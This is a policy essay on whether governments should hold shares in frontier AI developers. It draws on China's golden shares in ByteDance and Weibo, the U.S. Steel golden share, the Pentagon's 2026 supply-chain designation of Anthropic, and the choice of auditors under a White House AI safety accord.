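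Shares can take the place of regulation only if signs of danger appear inside the company first and the managers report them to the board. The state's director needs a veto or enough votes to act on them. She also has to care more about the hospitals than about the share price or the president's wishes. Finally, it must be difficult to give a regulator the same information and powers without shares. Otherwise the state could have the benefits of ownership without the conflict of interest.

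Most defenders of public ownership of AI want democratic control in general and say less about early warnings. Senator Sanders comes closest to the argument when he says, in a passage quoted by Schneier on Security, that voting shares and equal representation on each company's board would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The Nation (2026) also treats public equity as a question of whether the public gets a say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and supports nationalizing the two companies, but only if investors lose faith in them. The site had objected that Sanders's fund would tie the public interest to share prices, but that objection would matter much less if the shares were nearly worthless.

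In *China's golden tech grab* (Oman Observer, 2022), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes the argument about information and speed, though she doubts that it works in practice. Her example is the ride-hailing company Didi. In 2021, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), advised Didi to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing in New York. Didi listed anyway and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually left the New York exchange. Zhang suggests that a state director might have vetoed the listing at the start. But the CAC already knew about Didi's plans, so the example is better evidence that a veto is useful than that a board seat brings information.

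The argument for using shares in place of regulation does not support the kind of stake President Trump has discussed. According to Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry’s power problem*, that stake would carry no voting rights and no board seat. It would give the government a financial reason to want a launch to go ahead, but no new way to stop one.

### One per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary

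*Special management shares* are small holdings that give the Chinese state extra rights in a private company. *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by Sayari, which sells corporate ownership data, traces them to a 2013 proposal by Xi Jinping. Xi wanted media companies to attract private and foreign money while remaining under the state's influence. In 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt the system.

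The best-documented case is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On 30 April 2021, a company called WangTouZhongWen bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) lists WangTouZhongWen's three state owners: a fund controlled by the CAC, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The stake cost 2 million yuan, or about $310,000, according to a *Financial Times* investigation in the NZ Herald. At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth about $31 million, although ByteDance was then the world's largest private technology company, so the state was clearly buying rights rather than profits.

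WangTouZhongWen could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC's division for supervising online comments. The company charter gives Wu a say over strategy, investment, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

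Wu has much more power over content. Under the bylaws, the subsidiary needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as its chief censor. He may also chair its "content safety committee" or choose the chair, and can call a board meeting at any time. A 1% shareholder would normally have none of these rights.

The CAC also regulates ByteDance's AI. In July 2023, it and six other central government bodies issued rules for generative AI services offered to the Chinese public (Library of Congress' *China* (2023)). A provider whose service could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must file its model and algorithm with the authorities. According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the CAC's provincial offices pass model filings to the national office, which publishes a list of the successful ones. So the same agency controls one of the funds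 behind Wu's appointment and decides which of ByteDance's models reach the public.

### What the Chinese state has done with its shares

Company documents show Wu's powers but not how he has used them. Neither the *Financial Times* nor Bloomberg, whose report BusinessLIVE carried, describes any decision he blocked. The documents also predate the 2023 AI rules and cover ByteDance's media platforms, so his power may not extend to its chatbots.

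The state's motives are also partly inferred. Bloomberg found it unclear why the government had invested. Sayari, citing press reports, says the government wanted to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after the first Trump administration tried to force a sale. That may be right, but Yang and Goh (2021) report that the holding is not a stake in TikTok or in ByteDance's parent company. The purpose is clearer at Alibaba, where the CAC's fund took 1% of a subsidiary in January 2023. Two people involved told the *Financial Times* that the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. But the evidence that the new director works for the CAC is that a mid-level official has the same name.

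It is also unclear whether the shares have won firms favourable treatment. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* names ByteDance and the AI company SenseTime among the first developers whose models were approved under the 2023 rules. The CAC's fund had invested in both. But Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the list, and nobody can tell whether a state shareholder helped without knowing which developers failed or had to wait.

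Weibo, a social media platform, is the best test of whether a board seat can replace regulation. A company owned by the CAC's fund bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary in April 2020 and, according to a Weibo filing quoted by Gadgets 360, won the right to appoint one of three directors. The CAC still fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021. In December it fined the platform again and publicly reprimanded its executives, and Weibo's shares fell almost 10% that day.

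Zhang takes this as a sign that golden shares do not shield companies from the regulator. But the 44 fines totaled just over $2 million, about $46,000 each, and nobody knows what a similar company without a state director would have paid. The fines are stronger evidence that a board seat doesn't prevent violations. Zhang's explanation is that boards rarely discuss the daily handling of posts and user data, where most of the violations occur. ByteDance's content committee may be an attempt to solve this problem by putting the state's director closer to daily operations.

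An AI firm's board would have the same difficulty. It might debate whether to launch a model, but it would be less likely to discuss whether an engineer had cut a safety test from three weeks to one.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is a useful comparison because it brings control without any direct claim on profits. Joe Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of the company in January 2025, citing national security. Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which included the golden share. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list what the government can now block:

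- cuts to the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028
- a change of name or headquarters, or a move of the company's legal home abroad
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- major purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign supplies

The government can also appoint and remove one director. It has no other votes, receives no dividends and cannot transfer the share. It therefore has little temptation to protect an investment, though a president who promised to save steel jobs still has a political interest in the company.

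U.S. Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name, then to the Treasury and Commerce departments after he leaves office. A White House official nevertheless said that future presidents could use the vetoes personally, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). Two people told The Spokesman-Review that Nippon had wanted the government's influence to expire after three or four years, but Lutnick and his colleagues insisted that it be permanent.

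In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump then passed the vetoes to William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade. Trump appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. Kimmitt also heads the International Trade Administration, whose findings can raise duties on foreign steel. If higher duties would keep an unprofitable plant open, he has a reason to want them even though the government earns no dividends.

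### A plant in Illinois

The only reported use of the vetoes concerns Granite City, Illinois. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs there but would not lay off any of the roughly 800 workers. It reversed the decision on 19 September. The White House later said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", a message Lutnick delivered. The Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reported that U.S. Steel would not discuss this account.

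If the White House is right, the case supports the argument about speed, because an agency would have struggled to write a rule about steel slabs in two weeks. But the government seems to have won by only threatening a veto, so there was no formal decision for anyone to read or challenge.

The merger terms also contained the protection for Granite City. S&P Global reports that these terms forbid the company to close, idle or sell the plant before 18 June 2027, and its other plants before 18 June 2035, with a few exceptions. The government could perhaps have enforced this promise without a share. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, told S&P Global that the golden share was in many ways "not that different" from what reviewers often require, including directors approved by the government.

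*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the best legal defence of the arrangement. An ordinary agreement sets fixed limits, whereas a veto lets the company explain why it wants to close a plant and lets officials agree if conditions have changed. This flexibility would be valuable in AI, where a safety limit may become obsolete within months. The comment also argues that a golden share obliges a company to act loyally towards the government as a shareholder. This seems less convincing, because a veto can stop managers from doing something the government dislikes but can't make them volunteer bad news.

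### Regulation by deal

The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called the US government's response to the 2008 financial crisis *regulation by deal*. Officials arranged rescues and takeovers one company at a time, often under old laws written for other purposes. In *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, a summary of their work, Davidoff (2008) attributes this style partly to the investment bankers on the government's team. He writes that officials "pushed the limits" of their statutory authority and that the result was not particularly coherent.

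A deal can be faster than a rule because it avoids several legal steps. Normally, a US agency must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. The government must pay compensation if it takes private property, and company law protects shareholders against abuse by whoever is in control. *Transactional Administration* (2018), a later article by the two professors, describes the crisis deals as a way around all these limits. The professors accept that deals may sometimes be necessary, especially when markets could collapse over a weekend.

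U.S. Steel's terms include a minimum-price rule that the public never had a chance to comment on. According to S&P Global, the company may not let its average price on the spot market, where it sells steel for immediate delivery, fall below 85% of a six-month average of the market index. At the late June 2025 index price of $865 a ton, the floor would be about $735. An analyst doubted that the rule would affect many sales, since most of the company's contracts fix prices or link them to an index. Even so, the carmakers and builders who might pay the minimum price had no formal say in it. The full security agreement is still secret because the law on reviews of foreign investment requires confidentiality.

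Courts offer little protection against such terms. As the Harvard comment explains, judges cannot review the president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. They can in principle review the conditions in an agreement, but only against a threat that the president has defined. Constitutional claims remain possible. The comment correctly adds that a golden share requires the company's consent, but if U.S. Steel had refused, the takeover would have stayed blocked.

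A company that agrees to give the government shares has the clearest right to challenge the deal in court, but it rarely wants to. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for nearly 80% of the company. In *Starr International v. United States*, a judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the other shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out their claim in 2017 because it belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue.

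Legal scholars disagree about how much the law restrained officials during the financial crisis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis* notes that Davidoff and Zaring found real constraints where the blogger and his co-author Adrian Vermeule saw gaps the executive could exploit. Officials eventually asked Congress for broader powers, but with AI they may never run out of money and have to ask.

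### One company at a time

A veto over OpenAI would not stop Anthropic, xAI or Google from releasing an equally dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a disastrous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 59%. If the state's director made OpenAI perfectly safe, the chance would fall to 49%. A general rule that only halved the risk at each company would reduce it to 34%. The veto might do even less good if OpenAI's impatient customers moved to a more reckless competitor.

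Terms can spread from one company to another. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes the steelworkers' union bargaining with U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs at the same time. The golden share does not bind Cleveland-Cliffs, but labour experts thought the union might use it to demand similar job guarantees there. AI developers have no industry-wide union that could do the same, but large customers might ask other developers to match any safety promises OpenAI had made.

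The effect of the vetoes also depends heavily on who holds them. One of these experts, Alvin Velazquez, said that the golden share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but called it a "wild card" under one without that commitment. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a similar point about AI, arguing that Trump's purchases set a precedent that Sanders now wants to use for very different ends. The next president would also inherit any power created by statute, but the statute would at least define the purpose of that power.

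### Instructions that escape public law

The need for some limits on the state is clearest when an owner can influence speech, for example by choosing an editor-in-chief. If an American agency ordered OpenAI to stop its chatbot from criticising the president, the company could sue under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and would very probably win. If a director appointed by the government suggested the same thing in a private board meeting, there might be no order to challenge, and the other directors might agree because they wanted an export licence.

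American law addresses part of this problem. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it for public goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An existing private developer with one government director would not meet that test. The developer could still sue if officials threatened it, but it would have to prove the threat, and its managers would have to be willing to take legal action against a shareholder that also regulated them.

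Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* recommends that a separate fund hold any public stake, with limited votes or none at all. Legislators would set safety rules in general laws, and independent regulators and courts would enforce them. This would prevent most secret instructions from the state to the firm, but the state would also lose the quick veto that voting shares can provide. The proposal is therefore attractive only if a regulator can also act quickly.

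### Information and speed without shares

Regulators can have good access to a company without owning any of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at each nuclear plant, where they can enter the control room and read maintenance records. A similar inspector at OpenAI would have a desk near the testing team and could read test results before the board did. The inspector might learn more than a director would, because directors mostly depend on what managers choose to show them.

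An inspector's legal position is also simpler than a director's. A director's divided loyalties may leave her unsure whether she can pass the company's secrets to a safety agency, but reporting to the agency is an inspector's job. Legislators can also require companies to report problems themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

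Regulators can act fast if the law gives them emergency powers. The US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash. It acted later than most of its foreign counterparts, but it did not need a new rule or a seat on Boeing's board. Its order covered every American airline that flew the plane. In June 2026, the White House got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol without owning any shares in the company, although it did so informally.

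Ownership only partly enables the state to deal with unforeseen dangers. U.S. Steel's charter lists the actions that need the government's consent, and officials had to think of them in advance, just as legislators do. The government cannot use its golden share to stop the company from moving jobs to non-union plants within the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Similarly, a golden share that covered only public launches would be useless if the danger came from a model that a developer used only internally. A government would need a majority of the votes, or close to it, to deal with whatever came up.

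| | Passive 10% stake | Golden share | Half the votes | Regulator with inspectors and emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early information | No more than other shareholders get | Through one director | Yes | Yes |
| A quick veto | No | On listed matters | Yes | On matters within its legal powers |
| Power over unforeseen matters | No | Little | Yes | If the law is broad enough |
| Covers competitors | No | No | Only those the state also owns | Yes |
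| State profits from the company, apart from tax | Yes | No, if it pays no dividends | Yes, a great deal | No |

### What ownership still adds

A large shareholding gives the state power over ordinary business decisions that a regulator would rarely control. The state could replace a chief executive who kept ignoring the safety team, or move a thousand engineers from building new models to testing old ones. A regulator could fine the company or block its products, but few democracies would let it choose the managers. The power to choose them is an advantage if the main danger is that a developer's leaders have the wrong priorities.

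Using shares in place of regulation is also risky, because a state can use its votes for purposes unrelated to safety. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* gives the example of Renault, in which the French government had held shares for decades. In April 2015, the government used its position to override the carmaker's board in a dispute over whether long-term shareholders, including the state, should get double votes.

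A government may also be able to get shares when it cannot pass a law. Trump needed no new statute for the U.S. Steel agreement, and Congress has not passed a general licensing law for AI models. A president who feared an imminent disaster might reasonably prefer a veto over one developer to no power at all. But if Congress has considered such a power and refused to grant it, getting it through a deal is hard to justify except in an emergency, and a permanent share would outlast the emergency.

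The remaining benefit of owning shares is financial. A fund with ordinary shares in OpenAI can give the public more of the company's profits than taxes and fees bring in, which a regulator can't do. The fund could collect its dividends without a board seat or any power over a launch.

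## Regulating a frontier AI developer that the state partly owns

Suppose a public fund owned OpenAI shares without votes or a board seat, a separate safety agency tested OpenAI's models, and the two never communicated. This would satisfy the OECD and remove most of the conflicts that come from giving one minister both roles. But the government would still buy AI models, promote the companies that make them and use them in military operations, and any of these interests can distort regulation. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully against Anthropic, at a time when the government owned no shares in any frontier developer.

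### Few companies and no agreed test

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, compete to build the most capable American models. With so few companies, a general rule can have the same effect as an order addressed to one of them. For example, an official who limits the hacking ability of AI models may know that only Anthropic's next model exceeds the limit. Officials could hardly work out which manufacturers would gain from a limit on salt in processed food, because it affects thousands of them.

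Testers can measure whether a model completes a hacking exercise, but they also have not agreed on the score at which a release should stop. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that the framework's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites it does not state. Until somebody supplies these, officials must rely on their own judgement. As with telephone fees, a decision that helps the state's company could then look like a technical one.

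The people best able to set a standard mostly work for the developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An agency short of engineers would probably adopt much of what those companies produced. If the state owned part of OpenAI, OpenAI's engineers would also be the easiest for officials to consult, which could give the company some of the influence that Belgium's telephone company had over its competitors' products.

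### The state as customer, promoter and military user

A government agency that depends on a model has a reason to keep it in service. Suppose a tax office uses ChatGPT to answer a million letters a month, and the safety agency then finds a serious flaw. Withdrawing the model would leave the tax office with a huge backlog, and its head would tell the cabinet so. The pressure to keep a model in service grows with use, whether or not the state owns shares in the developer.

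The government also promotes the industry. When the administration presented the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials who promote AI may sincerely believe that safety rules do more harm than good, and voters may agree. But an official who has promised voters growth from AI will find it harder to announce that a model is too dangerous to sell.

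Military and intelligence agencies have a more complicated interest, because they may see a weapon in a capability that a safety agency considers dangerous. If the safety agency discovers that a model can break into foreign power grids, for example, they might want to delay the public release so that only they can use the model, or to hurry the developer so that they get it sooner.

| The state's interest | How it could distort regulation | If a separate fund held any shares |
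|---|---|---|
| Value of its shares | Leniency towards its own company, strictness towards competitors | Much weaker among officials; the president would still direct both sides |
| Tax revenue | Leniency towards the whole industry | Unchanged |
| Reliable software for its agencies | Reluctance to withdraw a model they use | Unchanged |
| Political credit for growth | Reluctance to admit danger | Perhaps stronger, if the fund paid voters a dividend |
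| Military and intelligence use | Favour for developers that cooperate, pressure on those that refuse | Unchanged |

The Trump administration has brought several of these interests together in one body. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Scott Bessent is also a member (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). As Treasury secretary, he would be an obvious choice to manage federal shares in a developer.

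By the middle of that month, the task force had started work under a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the Treasury owned shares in OpenAI and every member saw these reports, Bessent might learn of a dangerous failure before other investors did. Strict separation would require him to stay out of any discussion of the reports, and probably to leave the task force.

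### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

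Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has a serious argument that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (summarised in Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). If planning software rejects a lawful instruction during a battle, the commander can't stop to negotiate with the supplier. There is also a democratic case for letting elected politicians, rather than a company, decide which lawful weapons the country uses.

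The Pentagon could have bought a different model without designating any supplier a security risk. A private customer can also change suppliers and tell its subcontractors what to leave out of its orders, but no statute lets it officially label the old supplier a security risk. Such a label may put off customers who have nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic argues that the designation exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade association CCIA, which represents technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

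The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes the ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude as a security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

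The two rulings concern different laws, so they don't formally contradict each other, and both may be right about the facts. An employer can have good grounds to fire a worker and still fire him because he complained to a newspaper. One court could uphold the dismissal because the grounds were good, and another could reject it because of the motive. To tell whether the Pentagon was biased, one would have to know whether it would have designated a company that refused the same terms quietly.

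The dispute is unresolved, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The panel had accepted that the Pentagon could exclude the company immediately on urgent national security grounds. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction.

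A company can therefore accuse a state of partiality, and win in at least one court, even when the state has no ownership stake. The case is weaker evidence that the government generally favours Anthropic's competitors. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that in June the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 within days of restricting Anthropic's models, and lifted those restrictions at the end of the month. Four days after the defeat in the appeals court, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord with executives from its competitors. The dispute seems to have been mainly about military use.

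Government ownership of shares could have eased or worsened the dispute. For illustration, if the state had owned 10% of Anthropic and the company had been worth $500 billion, a designation that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost the government $500 million. That is well over twice the value of the Pentagon contract, and the Treasury might have objected. If the state had instead owned 10% of OpenAI, Anthropic could have alleged a financial motive as well as a political one. The Pentagon would have found this hard to disprove, even if OpenAI's share price had played no part in its decision.

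### Four kinds of stake

What shares would add to the state's other interests depends on which companies it holds and who regulates them.

| The state's holding | Who gains from lenient rules | Who may suffer unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Passive 10% of one developer | That developer and its investors, including the state | Its closest competitors |
| Equal stakes in every leading domestic developer | All of them, and the state | Newcomers and foreign developers |
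| Majority control of one developer | The state, as main owner and often as user | Every private developer, and the company's minority shareholders |
| A foreign state's stake in a developer regulated elsewhere | The developer and the foreign state | The developer itself; its competitors in the foreign state's own market |

In every case, lenient rules also endanger people who own no shares and never use the product.

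A state with a passive 10% stake in OpenAI would have the clearest motive to favour it over Anthropic, since many of the customers Anthropic lost would probably go to OpenAI. The state would have less reason to hinder smaller developers, since doing so would bring OpenAI little business.

Moon describes Sam Altman's plan for a 5% stake in every leading developer. The table compares that plan with a stake in only one developer, assuming that five developers share the market. It gives the state's gain or loss as a shareholder from three events, each involving $1 billion of after-tax profit.

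| Event | State owns 10% of one developer | State owns 5% of all five |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion moves to that developer from one of the others | +$100 million | $0 |
| A safety rule costs the five developers $1 billion, shared equally | −$20 million | −$50 million |
| A newcomer takes $1 billion from the five, in equal parts | −$20 million | −$50 million |

Equal stakes remove the state's reason to favour one of the five developers over another, but the state loses two and a half times as much from a general safety rule or a successful newcomer. It loses more because it owns more in total, not because its shares are spread out. If it owned only 2% of each developer, it would lose $20 million in the last two rows, the same as with 10% of one. Governments that want to be even-handed should therefore consider the total size of their holdings as well as whether they are equal.

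Equal state stakes in all five developers may also reduce the number of complaints. If the state favors OpenAI, Anthropic has a reason to object and the lawyers and engineers to do it well, but none of the five will complain if the state is lenient with them all. Objections would then have to come from newcomers, who can rarely afford a long lawsuit, or from members of the public, who may not know about the leniency.

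A government could exclude newcomers without intending to. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment company Schellman, warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford expensive safety assessments (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Officials might require such assessments for good reasons and still lead a company with 30 employees to give up. If the state owned shares only in the established developers, it would have less reason to find a cheaper test. A standing rule that the state gets the same stake in any newcomer above a certain size would help, though the newcomer would still have to survive until it reached that size. Sanders's bill has a threshold of this kind.

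Competition law would be another problem. A state with shares in all five developers would earn more if they stopped undercutting each other's prices, and the companies have already agreed to meet regularly about safety. Most of these meetings will be harmless, but the Federal Trade Commission would have to detect any collusion, and the president can dismiss its members since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*.

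The state would gain the most from lenient rules if it had majority control of one developer, but it would also have the most power to make that developer careful. The state's directors could order another month of testing without asking a regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under this proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and whistleblowers would have extra protection.

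These safeguards operate inside the project, which matters because a rule about public releases would not stop the military from using a model before anyone finished testing it. But the board might depend on the same politicians who wanted the model quickly, since after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members.

Private competitors would be at a disadvantage because the state could reserve military contracts and scarce computing time for its own developer, and could keep its reasons secret on security grounds. An independent regulator might resist, as the nuclear regulator did when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors, but it would have to oppose the government's largest AI project.

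A foreign state that owned 10% of OpenAI could not write American rules, but it might bargain over them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could offer land and electricity for data centres in exchange for looser controls on chip exports. American officials might distrust the foreign shareholder and refuse OpenAI a contract it deserved. The Emirates, in turn, might treat OpenAI's competitors unfairly in its own market.

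A US government stake could also affect how other governments regulate the company. If the US Treasury owned 10% of OpenAI, a $1 billion fine from the European Commission would cost the Treasury about $100 million, and the president could tell voters that the EU was taking their money. The US government might threaten tariffs over a fine on any large American company, but public ownership would make the threat easier to justify at home. European officials might then treat OpenAI more leniently than a European start-up with no government behind it.

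### Testing the safeguards

The usual safeguards work unevenly across these cases.

| Safeguard | Passive 10% of one | Equal stakes in all | Majority control of one | Foreign state's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of holdings and contacts | Helps competitors to complain | Adds little if everyone knows about the stakes | Adds little about ownership; contacts still matter | Most useful, since a fund can obscure the real owner |
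| Barriers to sharing information | Workable | Workable | Mostly unworkable, because the state's directors need the information | Needed for security as well as fairness |
| Published reasons | Let competitors compare decisions | Need a benchmark from outside the group | Useful unless the state claims secrecy | Let the developer contest suspicion |
| Outside auditors | Useful if the state doesn't choose them | Could reveal general laxity | Weak if the owner hires them | Useful if the local regulator trusts them |
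| Appeal to courts | Competitors would use it | Only outsiders would | Competitors would face claims of secrecy | The developer would use it |
| Duty to sell | Removes the financial motive | Removes it, but gives up the public's return | Hard, because few buyers would be acceptable | The local government might have to order the sale |

Disclosure takes little effort and there is little reason to omit it, though it does not change the state's motive to favour a company it partly owns. A register of every meeting between OpenAI's executives and the officials who manage the state's shares would help journalists spot a call in the week before a launch.

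Information barriers are harder to maintain in AI than in older industries because AI has few experts. An engineer who tests models for the government in March might be the best person to value the government's shares in September. She couldn't forget what she had learned, so she would have to wait before changing jobs. The barrier would also have to apply to senior officials, who are the most likely to ignore it.

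Publishing the agency's reasons for its decisions protects well against favouritism between companies, but less well against leniency towards all of them. If the agency spends ten days on each of five developers' models, readers can see that it treated the developers alike, but they cannot tell whether ten days were enough. To show that they were, the agency would need criteria fixed in advance, or test results from a foreign government that owned none of the companies. Some reasons must stay secret for a while, because a detailed account of how a model could attack a hospital would help attackers.

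Courts can protect a company that the government treats harshly, but they are slow. Anthropic can afford to litigate in two courts at once, and it still had no final answer by late November. A small developer might have run out of money by then. The appeals court also accepted that the Pentagon could act first on urgent grounds, so a company has to argue about its reputation after the damage is done. The earlier enforcement cases suggest that courts offer the public much less protection when a regulator is too lenient.

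A duty to sell would end the state's financial interest in a developer, but officials might be tempted to hold back bad news until after the sale. Congress could reduce this temptation by setting the sale dates years ahead and requiring a tenth of the holding to be sold each quarter, so that the share price in any one week had little effect on the total proceeds. Such sales would be difficult while the developer was unlisted. A duty to sell also defeats the purpose of a permanent wealth fund, so it suits shares that a government acquires in a rescue better than shares it holds to pay citizens a dividend.

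None of these measures would stop the government from buying a developer's AI or using it for military purposes. Published reasons and proper notice would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. A duty to sell shares would have made no difference, because the government held no shares in Anthropic.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The White House accord is the best current example of outside auditing in the industry. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

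- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

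In early December the companies each agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for the board committee to meet by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A committee could hold its first review before the auditor had found anything, and the auditor might spend its first month without minimum standards to check the company against.

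Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments, so she would benefit from strict qualifications that it could meet, but her examples are convincing. A developer could agree a narrow scope with a friendly firm and advertise the favourable report, or it could hire the firm that designed its controls. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality reviews.

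Companies listed on American stock exchanges also pay their financial auditors, but under tighter rules. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the law bars the auditor from selling most consulting services to the same client, and a public oversight board inspects the auditor's work. The AI accord has a board committee but no equivalent of the consulting ban or the public oversight board.

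A field experiment in India suggests that how auditors are hired and paid affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat. Under the usual system, the plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, and emissions are also easier to measure than an AI model is to evaluate.

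If the state owned shares in the developer, an auditor chosen by the government and hoping for more government work might hesitate to write a report that cost the government money. Even if the state held equal stakes in every developer, a mild report would please both the company and the state. It would be better for a body outside the executive, such as the Government Accountability Office, to assign qualified auditors by lot, and for a levy on all developers to fund a fixed fee. However, there would be few qualified auditors, and many would have worked for a developer.

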